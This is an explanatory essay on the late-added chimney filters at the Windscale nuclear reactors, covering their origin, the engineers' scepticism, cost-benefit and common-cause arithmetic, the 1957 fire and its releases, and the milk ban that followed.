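# The Windscale chimney filters and the value of late-added safety measures, from nuclear reactors to AI

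## The Windscale reactors and the idea of an added safety layer

The Windscale Piles were two nuclear reactors, then usually called "piles", on the Cumberland coast of north-west England. They made plutonium for Britain's atomic bombs from 1950 until October 1957, when a fire in the first led to the closure of both. Each had a chimney about 120 metres tall with a bulky filter gallery at the top, which the builders added after work on the chimneys had begun. Engineers on the project called the filters "Cockcroft's Follies", after the physicist who insisted on them. During the fire, the filters caught most of the radioactive dust, but not the iodine vapour.

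The filters are one of many safety measures that were added late, around a design rather than within it. Other industries have fitted such measures or declined to, and AI developers now place comparable checks around models they have already trained. Judging whether people generally undervalue these late additions takes both history and simple arithmetic.

### Plutonium in a hurry

British scientists worked with the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, in the later years of the war. After the war the exchange of information nearly stopped, and the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 wrote the break into law. *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (Hampshire, 2025) presents the Piles as the result of this break, because Britain wanted a bomb and now had to make the material for it alone. Planners chose plutonium over uranium-235, the other possible explosive, because they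 expected a uranium bomb to need about ten times as much material. Plutonium hardly exists in nature but forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons inside a reactor, so the programme needed a large reactor before it could have a bomb.

The Windscale programme had money for safety margins but very little time. A secret cabinet committee decided in January 1947 to build the bomb, and during 1948 the military chiefs asked for 200 bombs by 1957. Construction at Windscale began in September 1947 and the first Pile was running in October 1950, according to Cocroft (2006), in *England’s Atomic Age*. Gowing (1974), in *Canada's Plutonium Contribution to Britain's Nuclear Weapons Programme*, a set of excerpts from the official history, includes letters from 1949 that show the strain. Research for the Windscale factories, above all the plant that would extract the plutonium, was running six to twelve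 months late. Christopher Hinton, the engineer responsible, wrote that the urgency "demands that we take risks which are quite abnormal". Lord Portal, the official above him, replied that even a million pounds spent on margins for the unforeseen would be well spent.

Three men ran the main parts of the work and reported to Portal. Hinton led production from Risley, in Cheshire, and had to design and build the factories, including the Piles. According to Gowing, he knew nothing about atomic energy when the government recruited him. John Cockcroft directed research at Harwell, in Oxfordshire. He had helped to split the atom at Cambridge in 1932 and run the wartime atomic project in Canada. William Penney, who had worked on the American bomb, was in charge of weapons.

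Cockcroft headed a separate research establishment, and he pressed the filters on an engineering organisation that was already racing to finish the reactors. Popular accounts sometimes blur these roles. *Windscale Pile 1*, a page on the British government's website, calls him the "Windscale Chief Engineer", and the environmental group Bellona also describes him as the head engineer there. This mistake makes the filters seem like a builder's second thoughts about his own work.

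### Why the Piles used air

The Americans had made their wartime plutonium in water-cooled reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, and the British at first assumed that they would use water cooling too. That design was vulnerable to a loss of water. Water absorbs neutrons, so losing it would leave more of them free to split uranium, and the reactor's power would rise while the fuel had no cooling.

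At Hanford the main protection against this was distance. American rules required such a reactor to be at least 50 miles from any town of more than 50,000 people and 25 miles from any town of more than 10,000. The same rules would have excluded all of England and Wales. A water-cooled reactor of Hanford's size also needed about 140 million litres of exceptionally pure water a day.

Air cooling removed both difficulties. Risley engineers worked out that fins on the fuel cans and a better route for the air would greatly reduce the pumping power, and tests at Harwell showed that air at ordinary pressure could cool a reactor of the size they wanted. Hinton estimated that doing without water would save time and 40 per cent of the cost. In Cocroft's account, the need for plutonium as quickly as possible had at first favoured a copy of the proven Hanford design, and the planners chose air because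 they thought it inherently safer. If Hinton's estimate was right, the design they thought safer was also the quicker one. But because a loss of water could no longer cause a runaway, they relaxed the rules on location and chose the site of a wartime explosives factory at Sellafield, giving up some of the distance that the Americans relied on.

In 1946 R. G. Newell, an engineer who had worked on the Canadian project, proposed another design, in which a pressure vessel would enclose a gas-cooled reactor. This would have made the reactor safer and drawn more heat from a core of the same size. Hinton later asked for the second Windscale reactor to be pressurised, but ministers refused and authorised two open, air-cooled reactors.

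### From the fans to the open sky

Two blower houses, one on each side of the reactor, each had four large fans that blew air through ducts to the front of the core. There, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Remote control*, sets of vanes turned the air and spread it evenly across the whole face.

The core was a stack of about 50,000 graphite blocks, some 15 metres square and 7.5 metres deep. Graphite slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium atoms and keep the reaction going. The stack had 3,444 horizontal fuel channels, each ten centimetres wide (Cross, Mullineaux and colleagues, 2005, *Resolving the Technical Uncertainties in the Decommissioning of an Accident Damaged Reactor*). Every channel held a row of 21 uranium rods in finned aluminium cans. The air flowed along the channels, took heat from the fins, and passed into a collecting space at the back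 before going up the chimney.

Accounts differ on what drove the air through the reactor. Hampshire attributes the flow mainly to the chimney's natural draught, with help from fans. Cross and colleagues, who worked for the authority that was dismantling the reactor, write that the blowers forced the air through. They also report that the operators weighted cartridges with lead so that the flow would not eject them from the core, which favours their account. Nuclear Engineering International puts that flow at two tons of air a second.

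The cooling system was open at both ends. Fans drew in air from the Cumberland coast, blew it past hot uranium and released it over the same coast a few moments later. The filters in the blower houses were upstream of the core, so they could not catch anything the air picked up inside it. Concrete about two metres thick shielded the staff from the reactor's radiation, but ducts carried the air through it.

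Before the filters were added, the aluminium can around each uranium rod was the only barrier between the rod's fission products and the countryside. Fission products are the lighter, mostly radioactive elements formed when uranium atoms split, among them iodine, caesium and strontium. They build up inside the rod, and the can, or cladding, keeps them there. It also keeps air away from the uranium, which can catch fire when hot. If a can failed, the cooling air could feed a fire and carry its smoke up the chimney.

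A single barrier may be enough if it is good, but this one consisted of more than 72,000 separate cans, and routine operation was hard on them. Operators pushed fresh rods in at the front of a channel until the used ones dropped out at the back into a duct full of water. If, for illustration, each can had one chance in 100,000 of splitting in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one split somewhere in the core that year would be slightly better than even. The designers understood this and provided instruments to find burst cans. Samplers in the ducts could quickly show that a can had burst, and a scanning device behind the core could then locate it, though a full sweep of the channels took nearly an hour. Such instruments can shorten a leak, but they don't stop material that has already escaped.

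### Added layers and built-in safety

An add-on safety layer is a protective measure fitted around a system after its main design is settled. The chimney filters are a clear example because they acted only on what came out of the Pile and did not change how it made plutonium or how hot it ran.

Built-in safety comes from the way a system works, and it leaves less to contain. Cooling the Windscale reactors with air instead of water was an example, because a reactor with no water in its core cannot run away by losing it. But built-in safety only protects against particular accidents, and air cooling opened a path from the fuel to the atmosphere. Newell's pressure vessel would have blocked that path as part of the design.

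Engineers seldom rely on only one kind of safety measure. They use several protective layers so that one failure does not by itself cause the harm, an approach called defence in depth. At Windscale the cladding and the filters were two layers, and distance from towns was a weaker third. An add-on need not be late, since a designer can plan an outer layer from the start. Adding it late mainly affects its price and where it can go.

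### When a layer is worth its cost

A simple test compares what a layer costs with the harm it can be expected to prevent. Let p be the probability of the accident over the period in which the layer will be in place, L the loss if the accident happens without it, r the share of that loss which the layer would prevent, and C the full cost of the layer. It is worth fitting when

p × L × r > C

Suppose a plant has a one in 200 chance of a serious fire during its life, the fire would do £100 million of damage, and a filter would prevent 60 per cent of that damage. The filter is then worth 0.005 × £100 million × 0.6, or £300,000, and the owner should fit it if it costs less than that. An engineer who thinks the chance of fire is one in 2,000 will value the same filter at £30,000. The engineer and the owner can agree about everything they can measure, including the steel and the filter material,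 and still reach values that differ tenfold, because the probability of an accident that has never happened is mostly a matter of judgement.

Timing affects both C and p. Suppose the filter would have cost £100,000 in the original plans but costs £250,000 once the chimney is half built. The delay has wasted £150,000, but the filter still passes, because the only remaining choice is between paying £250,000 and going without. If the owner waits until the plant has run for half its life, and the danger is spread evenly over the years, half the danger has already passed. The filter is then worth only £150,000, so it fails at the same price. Delay can therefore make a good measure a poor one, but a late measure may still be worth adding.

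C must include the bill for the layer, the delay, and any new danger the layer introduces. At Windscale, the delay probably cost more than the steel. The share r needs the same care, because a filter may catch dust well but hardly any vapour. Where several accidents are possible, the test should use the sum of p × L × r over all of them. The test can also treat a small chance of a vast loss as equal to a large chance of a modest one. A government that could not cover the vast loss may reasonably pay more than the formula allows.

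Among 200 plants like the invented one, about 199 would close without ever having a fire, and their chimney filters would never be needed. All 200 owners would still have been right to pay for a filter, because whether the decision was sound depends on the odds when they made it, not on whether a fire later occurred.

### Layers that fail together

The usual argument for a second safety layer is based on multiplying the two layers' chances of failure. If each layer fails in one accident out of ten, both fail in one out of a hundred. This is correct only if the layers are independent, meaning that whatever causes one to fail does not make the other more likely to fail. In general, the chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails *given that the first has*, and the latter may be very different from one in ten.

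Suppose that five accidents in every hundred are violent enough to destroy both layers at once. In the rest, the layers fail independently, just often enough to keep each one's overall failure rate at one in ten. Testing each layer alone would therefore give the same results as before, but both would now fail in slightly more than five accidents out of a hundred, about five times the one in a hundred calculated by multiplying their failure rates. If every event that defeats the first layer also defeats the second, both fail in ten accidents out of a hundred, and the second layer adds no protection.

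Nuclear engineers call a single event that disables several protections a common cause. Hampshire quotes the historian Thomas Wellock on WASH-1400, the American reactor risk study of the 1970s, which found that the main contributors to risk were seemingly minor events such as small leaks, human error and common-cause events, rather than the catastrophic failure of a reactor vessel. The 72,000 cans at Windscale were vulnerable to a common cause. A flaw in the metal might occasionally split one can, but overheating in the graphite threatened every can nearby, so the risk could not be calculated as if each can failed independently.

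Dependence also changes the calculation for an added layer. A filter matters only in accidents that get past the cladding, so r should reflect its performance in the heat and smoke of those accidents. A test in clean, cool air may overstate that performance. The Windscale filters were fairly independent of the cans. They sat more than 100 metres above the ground and worked by a different physical principle, and a split can did not weaken them. But they were in the same stream of air as the core. According to the official inquiry, as quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, when the operators considered putting water on the burning reactor in 1957, one danger they had to weigh was a hydrogen-oxygen explosion that would blow the filters out.

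## Why the filters were fitted, and why they were mocked

The case for the filters began with Terence Price, a physicist who joined Harwell in 1947 at the age of 26. As a new recruit, he calculated what a fire in one of the Piles would release and found the result disturbing. Burning uranium gives off fine oxide dust as well as fission products, and all of it would have gone up the chimney.

He raised it in the committee that was designing the Piles. The chairman, an engineer called Leonard Owen, told him not to be silly. "Two tons of air go up chimney every second," Owen said, as Nuclear Engineering International quotes Price. "Can't filter that." The committee reportedly left the exchange out of its minutes, so the wording depends on Price's memory, and the magazine has printed two slightly different versions.

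Price persisted and went to John Dunworth, who was responsible for Harwell's own reactors. Through Dunworth, he reached Cockcroft, who was about to leave for the United States. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Cockcroft came back convinced that the Piles needed filters, but by then construction of both chimneys was well advanced.

By going to Cockcroft, Price had taken the question away from the engineers who had to build the Piles. They may have resented that as much as the filters. In excerpts published by the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, Gowing finds "a note of deference to scientists" in the atomic project that did not extend to engineers. Richard Wakeford, a professor at the University of Manchester, says in BBC News' *Windscale Piles* (2014) that the engineers would have seen Cockcroft as "sticking his nose in".

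### The dust at Oak Ridge

Cockcroft visited the laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which had an air-cooled graphite reactor, and was alarmed to learn that people had found particles of uranium oxide in the area around it. He then ordered filters for Windscale, following the example of another air-cooled research reactor at Brookhaven, near New York.

The Oak Ridge reactor was similar to the Piles but smaller. *An Account of Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Thirteen Nuclear Reactors* (Rosenthal, 2009) describes a graphite cube about seven metres across, holding 44,000 pieces of uranium in aluminium cans. The reactor started in November 1943 and eventually produced 4 megawatts of heat. Each Windscale reactor would produce at least 25 times as much, from more cans, again with aluminium between the uranium and the air. If the cans at Oak Ridge were leaking oxide into the countryside, Windscale's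 probably would too.

But investigators later traced the oxide to the chemical plant next door, where workers extracted plutonium from the used fuel. Rosenthal describes how used fuel fell from the back of the reactor into a canal, and operators moved it underwater straight into the adjoining plant. Blaming the reactor was an easy mistake, because particles on the ground nearby could have come from either building.

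Popular accounts usually leave this out and say that Cockcroft foresaw a fire. Hampshire writes that Cockcroft warned of uranium igniting at the rear of the reactor. Cockcroft's son Christopher told BBC News that his father had seen a fire as "probable". Christopher was 72 in 2014, so he was a small child when his father made the decision. In the same article, Wakeford doubts that anyone seriously expected a fire, even after the filters were in place.

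The two stories are compatible. Price's calculation about a fire reached Cockcroft before he left for America. A burning or corroding fuel rod gives off uranium oxide, so someone who had just heard Price's argument would have taken oxide outside a working reactor as a sign that a can had already failed, the first step toward a fire. Most likely, Price made Cockcroft worry about a fire, and the oxide at Oak Ridge then looked like evidence that the worry was justified. If so, Cockcroft took a possible fire seriously, which is a weaker claim than his son's.

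The false alarm mattered to the case for the filters because they could be useful in two ways. They would catch small, frequent leaks from split cans and dust from a rare fire. Suppose, with invented figures, that small leaks were certain to do £50,000 of harm over a Pile's life, that a fire had one chance in 200 of doing £10 million of harm, and that a filter would prevent 60 per cent of either. Each danger then adds £30,000 to the filter's value. A filter costing £40,000 is worth buying if both dangers are real, but not if the leaks are imaginary. The correction to the Oak Ridge report weakened the evidence for leaks but did not affect Price's argument about fire. The correction also came "later", on a date the histories leave vague, and it could no longer save the money once the steel was up.

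The correction also did not prove that the Oak Ridge reactor was clean. The Roane County News reports that the reactor's operators built a filter house for its cooling air in 1948, five years after it started. They evidently thought the air worth filtering, whatever the source of the dust. If the report is right, the Americans also added their filter late, but they had room to put it in a separate building on the ground.

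### Two hundred tons of steel at the top

The Windscale filters would have been best placed at the bottom of each chimney, where the ground could carry their weight and workers could reach them. But the first 21 metres of the chimney for Pile No. 1 were already standing when Cockcroft ordered the filters, so they had to go at the top. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Sixty two years on* (2019) gives the same reason. Hampshire says the builders added the filters only after the chimneys were complete. That may be true of the assembly, but the decision came earlier. Cockcroft must have given the order between Price's arrival in 1947 and the first Pile's start in October 1950, and World Nuclear News' *Cockcrofts witness final removal of Windscale galleries* dates the filters to the late 1940s.

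D. Dick, a structural engineer at the Ministry of Works, produced the design. Cockcroft's part was to insist on having filters, though the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Windscale from nuclear pioneer to decommissioning landmark* calls him the designer. The builders hoisted about 200 tons of structural steel some 120 metres, along with bricks, concrete and equipment. The last gallery to come down weighed 530 tonnes, according to BBC News.

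The galleries were so bulky because a filter works best when air passes through it slowly. By Owen's figure, about 2,000 cubic metres of warm air went up the chimney each second. (He may have been rounding up. Nuclear Engineering International puts the chimney's width at 12 metres and its draught at "over 20mph", and at 20 miles an hour it would carry only about half as much.) Slowing 2,000 cubic metres a second to a walking pace of one metre a second takes 2,000 square metres of filter, nearly eighteen times the cross-section of the chimney. The designers therefore had to widen the passage and pack a large area of material into it. The structure included a diffuser, a widening section that slows the air.

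Any filter also resists the flow, and in an air-cooled reactor less air means hotter fuel. The power needed to push air through a filter is the volume per second multiplied by the drop in pressure. At 2,000 cubic metres a second, a drop of 250 pascals, about a four-hundredth of atmospheric pressure, takes half a megawatt before any losses in the fans. The operators could compensate by using more fan power or by running the reactor at lower output.

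It is hard to tell how much the filters reduced output. Pile No. 1 ran about 30 per cent below its design rating at first, but Pile No. 2, with the same kind of filters, soon reached 90 per cent of its own rating. The filters can hardly explain that gap, and the second Pile's better graphite is a more likely reason.

### Money and time

Writers who call the filters expensive give no figure, and no reliable cost seems to survive. The steel, at least, was a small expense compared with the reactors. If each chimney needed 200 tons, at £100 a ton installed, the steel for both would have cost £40,000, while the estimate for two reactors was £30 million to £35 million. Concrete, filter material and work at that height would have raised the cost of the filters, perhaps many times over, but it could still have been a minor part of the project's total.

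Delay could easily have cost more than the steel. The site had more than 5,000 construction workers at its peak. At an assumed wage of £7 a week, a week's delay for the whole workforce would have cost £35,000 in pay, almost as much as all the steel. The government also wanted the plutonium by a fixed date. The engineers had orders to make Britain a nuclear power by 1952, according to BBC News, and they mocked the filters as an expensive and pointless delay.

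The filters were one of several things that slowed the work, and nobody has worked out how much of the delay they caused. In 1948 the engineers learned from an American visitor, Walter Zinn, that graphite under neutron bombardment expands mainly in one direction. They recalculated, found that their design would not work, and had to rearrange the blocks after construction had begun. Late that year the quality of the graphite suddenly fell because the refinery had mixed in oil from the wrong field. In August and September 1950, weeks before start-up, a team on the site trimmed a million cooling fins by hand because the reactor needed less aluminium in its core to run.

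### The sceptics' case in 1948

Owen objected because he thought the job impossible, not because of money, and the American examples would not have convinced him. From October 1948 a bed of sand cleaned the ventilation air of a plutonium extraction plant at Hanford and normally caught more than 99 per cent of the contamination. At about the same time American engineers were designing filters for a new test reactor in Idaho, but that reactor needed only about 15 kilograms of air a second, less than a hundredth of Owen's two tons. Owen probably knew little about either project, because American law had cut off the exchange of information. He was wrong about what engineers could build, but his doubt about the scale was reasonable.

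There were also practical reasons to doubt the filters. Filters clog and need replacing. Based on experience at Oak Ridge, the designers of the Idaho reactor expected their fine filters to last about 18 months, and they planned to lift out the old ones with a mobile crane. At Windscale, workers would have to replace filters at the top of a chimney. A filter left clogged would also restrict the cooling air, which could make the core hotter.

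Other engineers thought the filters would have nothing to catch. The uranium was sealed in cans of an aluminium alloy that Alan Cottrell, a Harwell metallurgist, had helped develop, and the designers expected the core to stay clean and free of corrosion. This argument was weaker than it sounds, because the planners thought it inevitable that a can would fail.

The better version of the case against the filters was that a single failure would be small. Each can held about 1/72,000 of the fuel. The detectors would pick up the leak, the operators would push the can out, and the chimney would dilute whatever had escaped. On this view, filters would be worth their cost only if many cans burned together. The nearest precedent was reassuring, since Oak Ridge had used air to cool thousands of aluminium cans since 1943 without a disaster.

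Even in 1948 there were reasons to expect that many cans might burn together, and the sceptics gave those reasons too little weight. Neutrons knock the atoms in graphite out of place, and the displaced atoms store energy, called Wigner energy, that can later escape as a burst of heat. William Marley, a Harwell physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, warned that such a release could make a fire in the reactor worse. Edward Teller, visiting Harwell from America in 1948, warned that it might set a fuel rod alight. The British scientists accepted that the danger existed but remained sure that it was small compared with the risks of water cooling. Many of Cockcroft's own colleagues therefore shared the engineers' low estimate of the danger.

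Someone in Owen's position, not knowing that one of the Piles would later burn, could therefore fairly argue that the filters might not work, would take time the project did not have, and guarded against an accident that most of the experts thought remote. But the experts had little basis for their confidence that it was remote. Nobody had run an air-cooled reactor of this size, and five good years at Oak Ridge, with a twenty-fifth of the heat, were little evidence of how likely a fire was at Windscale.

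Expense probably accounts for only a small part of the scepticism. The earliest objection on record is about feasibility. The managers at Risley took the order for filters calmly, but the engineers under them were unimpressed. Those engineers cared more about time than money, and the delay mattered so much to them because they believed the filters would never be needed. If they had thought a fire likely, they would have considered the filters worth a few weeks' delay.

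Adding the filters late made all of this worse. If someone had asked for them before the first concrete was poured, the builders could have put them at ground level, with less steel, less lifting and easier maintenance. Some of the extra work the engineers resented came from not having thought of filters earlier, and Price had met with the design committee while there was still time to avoid some of it.

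### Who called them a folly

A "folly" is a foolish act or a costly building with no practical use, often a tower that a landowner put up for show. The joke suited a large, odd-looking structure on top of a chimney.

Accounts disagree about who made the joke first. Nuclear Engineering International credits Hinton's office. BBC News and Hampshire attribute it to the engineers, and others add the construction workers. World Nuclear News reports that local people used it. The same joke may have started in the office at Risley, gone to the site with the engineers and spread from there to the villages. The claim about Hinton's office is the most specific, and it is plausible because his staff had to carry out Cockcroft's order, but Nuclear Engineering International cites no document for it.

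The date of the name is just as uncertain. It must have been coined after the filters were ordered, and it was in use before the fire of October 1957, because Price remarked afterwards that "the word folly did not seem appropriate after the accident". No dated use from the years between has been found, so it is unclear what the joke was originally about. If it began while the steel was going up, it was about the expense and the delay. If it began after investigators had traced the Oak Ridge dust to the chemical plant, the engineers were also laughing at Cockcroft for having ordered the filters because of a mistake.

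## The 1957 fire and what the filters caught

The fire began during maintenance on Pile No. 1. By October 1957, seven years of neutron bombardment had left a large store of Wigner energy in its graphite. To keep this energy from escaping in an uncontrolled burst, the operators released it deliberately from time to time by annealing. They warmed the graphite until the displaced atoms could move. Each atom gave off heat as it fell back into a regular position, and that heat freed other displaced atoms nearby, so the release could spread through the core without more heating by the operators.

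For example, if each gram of graphite holds 300 joules and needs about 1.2 joules to warm by one degree, releasing all the energy raises its temperature by 250 degrees Celsius. The operators had to release the energy from the whole core without overheating the fuel, and they had little guidance. The October anneal was Windscale's eighth, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The written instructions were a memo of fewer than a hundred words, according to David Mosey, the author of a study of reactor accidents, who is cited in the same publication.

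### Heating the core twice

To start an anneal, the operators turned down the cooling air and ran the reactor at low power until the fuel warmed the graphite around it. They did this on 7 October, but some of the graphite did not release its stored energy. The next day their instruments appeared to show the core cooling, so they heated it again.

The thermocouples (electrical thermometers) were where the fuel ran hottest in normal operation, but during an anneal the hottest fuel was nearer the front of the core. Parts of the core were still warming when the operators decided that the release had stalled.

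William Penney, the head of the weapons programme, led the official inquiry. His committee sat at Windscale from 17 to 25 October, interviewed 37 people and examined 73 exhibits, according to the summary of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. The committee blamed the second heating, which it said the operators had applied "too soon and too rapidly". It thought the heat had most probably split one or more fuel cans. The exposed uranium then oxidised, and the heat from this and from further releases of Wigner energy set the fuel on fire.

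The committee could not rule out another cause. Some channels held cartridges of lithium and magnesium, which the Pile irradiated to make tritium for weapons, and one of these may have failed first and caught fire. Lorna Arnold, the official historian who later studied the secret papers, concluded that the precise cause was still unclear. The difference matters little for the filters, because on either account uranium burned in a stream of air, which was the accident Terence Price had worried about ten years earlier.

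### Water and air

Nobody recognised the fire for about two days. On the afternoon of Thursday 10 October, workers found uranium glowing red in the channels. They tried to push the burning cartridges out with steel rods, but many of the cartridges had bent in the heat and stuck. The men then emptied the surrounding channels to make a fire break. By evening the fire had spread to about 150 channels, according to the official reassessment of 1960, *The Nuclear Reactor Accident at Windscale-October, 1957*.

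Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, climbed to the top of the reactor and looked down through the inspection holes. The Penney Report records a glow at the back of the core at 6.46 p.m., yellow flames by eight o'clock and blue flames half an hour later. Around dawn Tuohy had carbon dioxide pumped in, with no dramatic effect.

The remaining option was water. Water produces hydrogen on contact with very hot metal and graphite, so using it could have set off the explosion that the managers feared and destroyed the filters, the last barrier above the fire. Water in the channels might also have restarted the chain reaction. But waiting was dangerous too, because if the graphite went much above 1,200 degrees, it might release a further store of Wigner energy and set the whole core alight.

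At about nine on Friday morning the firemen turned on the hoses, gently at first. Staff watched for signs of hydrogen, but there was no explosion. Tuohy then switched off the fans, which had been running to keep the heat bearable for the firefighters, and saw the flames die. The fire chief kept the water flowing for another 30 hours, into Saturday 12 October.

Accounts differ on what put the fire out. The 1960 reassessment says it was the water, while Tuohy and Hampshire say it was the loss of air. Tuohy's account is more convincing because he was watching the core and saw no change when the water first went in. If he was right, the fans had been supplying the fire with air all night while driving its smoke up to the filters.

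### What came out of the chimney

The reactor's own instruments gave little information about the release, so scientists estimated it from the radioactivity in grass, soil and milk. They also tested air filters that towns in Britain and elsewhere in Europe were already using to study ordinary pollution. *Measurements of the radioactivity of the cloud from the accident at Windscale* (2020), a reprint of a Harwell report from 1961, covers the iodine, caesium and polonium on those filters.

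The 1960 reassessment estimated that the fire released 20,000 curies of iodine-131, 12,000 of tellurium-132, 600 of caesium-137, 80 of strontium-89 and only 2 of strontium-90. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays a second, about the activity of a gram of radium.) D. V. Booker, a Harwell scientist, had found the same imbalance in samples from the district. He reported in a 1958 paper that iodine was so strong in the first few days that it hid everything else. The British government released the paper in the Ministry of Defence's *Information regarding documents relating to physical measurements of activity in samples* (2019).

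Later work raised the estimates. Garland and Wakeford (2007), in *Atmospheric emissions from the Windscale accident of October 1957*, used a new analysis of the weather and found evidence that the cloud had spread further east than earlier studies assumed. *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* (McNally, Wakeford and colleagues, 2024) gives Garland and Wakeford's iodine figure as 1,800 terabecquerels, or about 49,000 curies, nearly two and a half times the 1960 figure. Garland and Wakeford thought they could estimate iodine, caesium and polonium-210 to within a factor of about two. The 1960 list omits polonium, which the Piles made for bomb triggers.

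They also found that the release had two peaks, probably of similar size. The first lasted from Thursday evening into the early hours of Friday, and the second from about 6 to 10.30 that morning. The filters were in place throughout the release. The wind carried the early material north-east and most of the later material south-east over England, and some of it reached Belgium, Germany and Norway.

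Iodine got through because it was a vapour. A filter of this kind catches solid particles that hit its fibres and stick, but gas molecules can pass between the fibres with the air. *Airborne Radioiodine*, a review of the chemistry, describes the Windscale iodine as mainly elemental, possibly with some organic compounds such as methyl iodide. Garland and Wakeford say their estimate may have missed some iodine that escaped in a different chemical form, but they think the amount was small.

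### Where the 95 per cent comes from

People usually quote a figure of 95 per cent for the filters. BBC News took it from Christopher Cockcroft, who said the filters caught about 95 per cent of the radioactive dust. Countryfile's *Britain's Chernobyl* gives "roughly 90%", but applies it to all the escaping radioactive material. World Nuclear News writes that the filters captured most of the contamination. None of the three cites a measurement, or Chamberlain's forty-page Harwell study of the releases, *Emission of Fission Products and Other Activities During the Accident to Windscale* (1981).

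These retellings apply a claim about dust to all the radioactive material. That wider claim is very unlikely to be true, because iodine, the largest item on the official list, mostly passed through the filters. So did gases such as xenon, which are not on the list.

The filters certainly caught something. Workers removed them soon after the fire because they were contaminated. For any one substance, the share they caught, e, is the amount on the filter divided by the amount that reached it. If R is the amount that escaped, the amount that reached the filter was

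R ÷ (1 − e)

A filter that catches 95 per cent cuts a release twentyfold, one that catches half cuts it twofold, and one that catches nothing leaves it unchanged. With the 1960 estimates for R, the amounts in curies would be:

| Isotope | Escaped | Reached the filters, if they caught half | Reached the filters, if they caught 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine-131 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 400,000 |
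| Tellurium-132 | 12,000 | 24,000 | 240,000 |
| Caesium-137 | 600 | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| Strontium-89 | 80 | 160 | 1,600 |
| Strontium-90 | 2 | 4 | 40 |

The first column is close to correct for iodine, with or without filters. The last column may be right for strontium, which mostly stays in solid particles. But the filters don't fully explain why so little strontium escaped. The 1960 reassessment reports that iodine escaped about 100 times more readily than strontium, relative to the amounts in the reactor. Some of that difference arose because most of the strontium never left the fuel during the fire.

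Caesium is the hardest case, and it matters most for the land because caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years. Caesium boils at about 670 degrees, and BBC News puts the fire at 1,300 degrees, so it would have left the fuel as a vapour and then condensed onto dust as the air cooled in the chimney. The filters could have caught whatever condensed before reaching them.

The filters may have caught 95 per cent of the coarse dust, but a rough count of the fuel suggests that they probably caught less of the caesium. The 150 burning channels held 21 rods each, and a rod contained about 2.5 kilograms of uranium, which makes nearly eight tonnes. If each tonne had produced 300 megawatt-days of heat, a reasonable figure for fuel meant to make bomb plutonium, the burning fuel would have contained about 8,000 curies of caesium-137. But for the filters to have caught 95 per cent and let 600 curies escape,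 12,000 curies must have reached them, more than the fuel held. If all 8,000 curies had gone up the chimney, the filters would have stopped about 92 per cent. If half had, they would have stopped 85 per cent. A larger escape, which the later studies suggest, would lower both figures.

### Leaks before the fire

The filters had already let radioactive dust through during ordinary operation. An estimated 12 kilograms of uranium escaped from the Piles as fine particles between 1954 and 1957.

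The most likely source was used fuel cartridges that had missed the water duct behind the core. These could split and lie in the hot air, slowly turning to oxide dust. Devanney, a blogger who favours nuclear power, describes stuck and broken cartridges and sporadic leaks as continuing problems at the Piles. Pushing a burst cartridge out of its channel was supposed to end a leak, but if the cartridge came to rest in the air duct, it went on leaking closer to the chimney.

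Strontium in the local fields confirms that material was escaping well before the fire. Fresh fission products contain much more strontium-89 than strontium-90, but strontium-89 decays within months, so the ratio of strontium-89 to strontium-90 falls as a deposit ages. In November 1957 the ratio was about 40 in material from the fire and about 1 in older deposits. On farms within two miles of the works it was generally below 2. At a ratio of 2, only one part in 39 of the strontium-90 would be from the fire, so the fire had contributed less than 3 per cent of the strontium-90 on most of those farms, and almost all the rest had come earlier. The deposits decreased quickly with distance from Pile No. 1, though the chemical plant on the same site may have added to them.

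The 12 kilograms also cast doubt on how well the filters worked in those years. If the filters had been catching 95 per cent of this dust, 240 kilograms of uranium must have reached them, as much as nearly a hundred rods contained. A core of more than 72,000 rods could have lost that much over three years, but it is a large amount. The filters were probably letting through more than 5 per cent of the dust, perhaps because the particles were very fine or the filters were in poor condition.

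According to an unconfirmed anecdote, staff had removed some of the filter elements to improve the airflow. Clogged filters did hold back the cooling air, but the leaks can be explained without the anecdote.

### The milk ban

A ban on milk limited people's exposure to the iodine. Iodine-131 settled on the grass that cows ate and passed into their milk within hours. In people, iodine collects in the thyroid, a small gland in the neck, so a modest amount can give the gland a large dose. Children were in the most danger because their thyroids are smaller and more sensitive.

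Booker's measurements show how little time there was. On the morning of Friday 11 October, milk from a farm at Sellafield contained 0.003 microcuries of iodine per litre. By the afternoon it contained 0.47, and a day later 1.32. The authorities had no agreed emergency limit for milk, and health staff worked one out over that weekend. They chose 0.1 microcuries per litre, which they calculated would keep the dose to a child's thyroid below 200 milligray. (A milligray is a unit of absorbed radiation. Natural background radiation gives the thyroid about one a year.)

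The milk ban started with 17 farms and grew within two days to an area of about 200 square miles. *District Surveys following the Windscale Incident, October 1957* (Dunster, Howells and Templeton, 1958, reprinted 2007) describes the monitoring programme that led to the ban. Laboratories tested more than 3,000 samples of milk in six weeks. Farmers poured away about three million litres, and the Atomic Energy Authority paid them £60,000.

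The ban could be short because iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days. The level in the milk halved in about five days, as rain washed the grass and farmers moved their cattle to winter feed. At that rate, the highest recorded level, 1.4 microcuries per litre, would fall to the limit in about 19 days. The authorities lifted the ban over most of the area within 25 days and on the worst-affected land after 44 days.

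Turning the milk into cheese or butter would also have worked, because the iodine would have decayed in storage. The 1960 reassessment says such products would have been safe. Devanney, drawing on Arnold's history, writes that officials considered this but rejected it for public relations reasons.

Even with the ban, monitoring found one child with a thyroid dose of about 160 milligray, and McNally and colleagues cite an estimate that some untested people could have received as much as 360. The most contaminated milk was 14 times the limit, so by the reasoning behind the limit, a child who kept drinking it without the ban might have received about 2,800 milligray. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, authorities in Soviet Ukraine failed to stop children in the worst-hit areas from drinking contaminated milk. Tens of thousands of them received more than 1,000 milligray, and thousands of additional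 cases of thyroid cancer followed.

The milk ban came later than the filters, since officials devised it while the reactor was still hot. It was also usefully independent of them, because it worked whether the iodine had arrived as dust or as vapour. But it protected people only from contaminated milk, not from what they had already breathed in.

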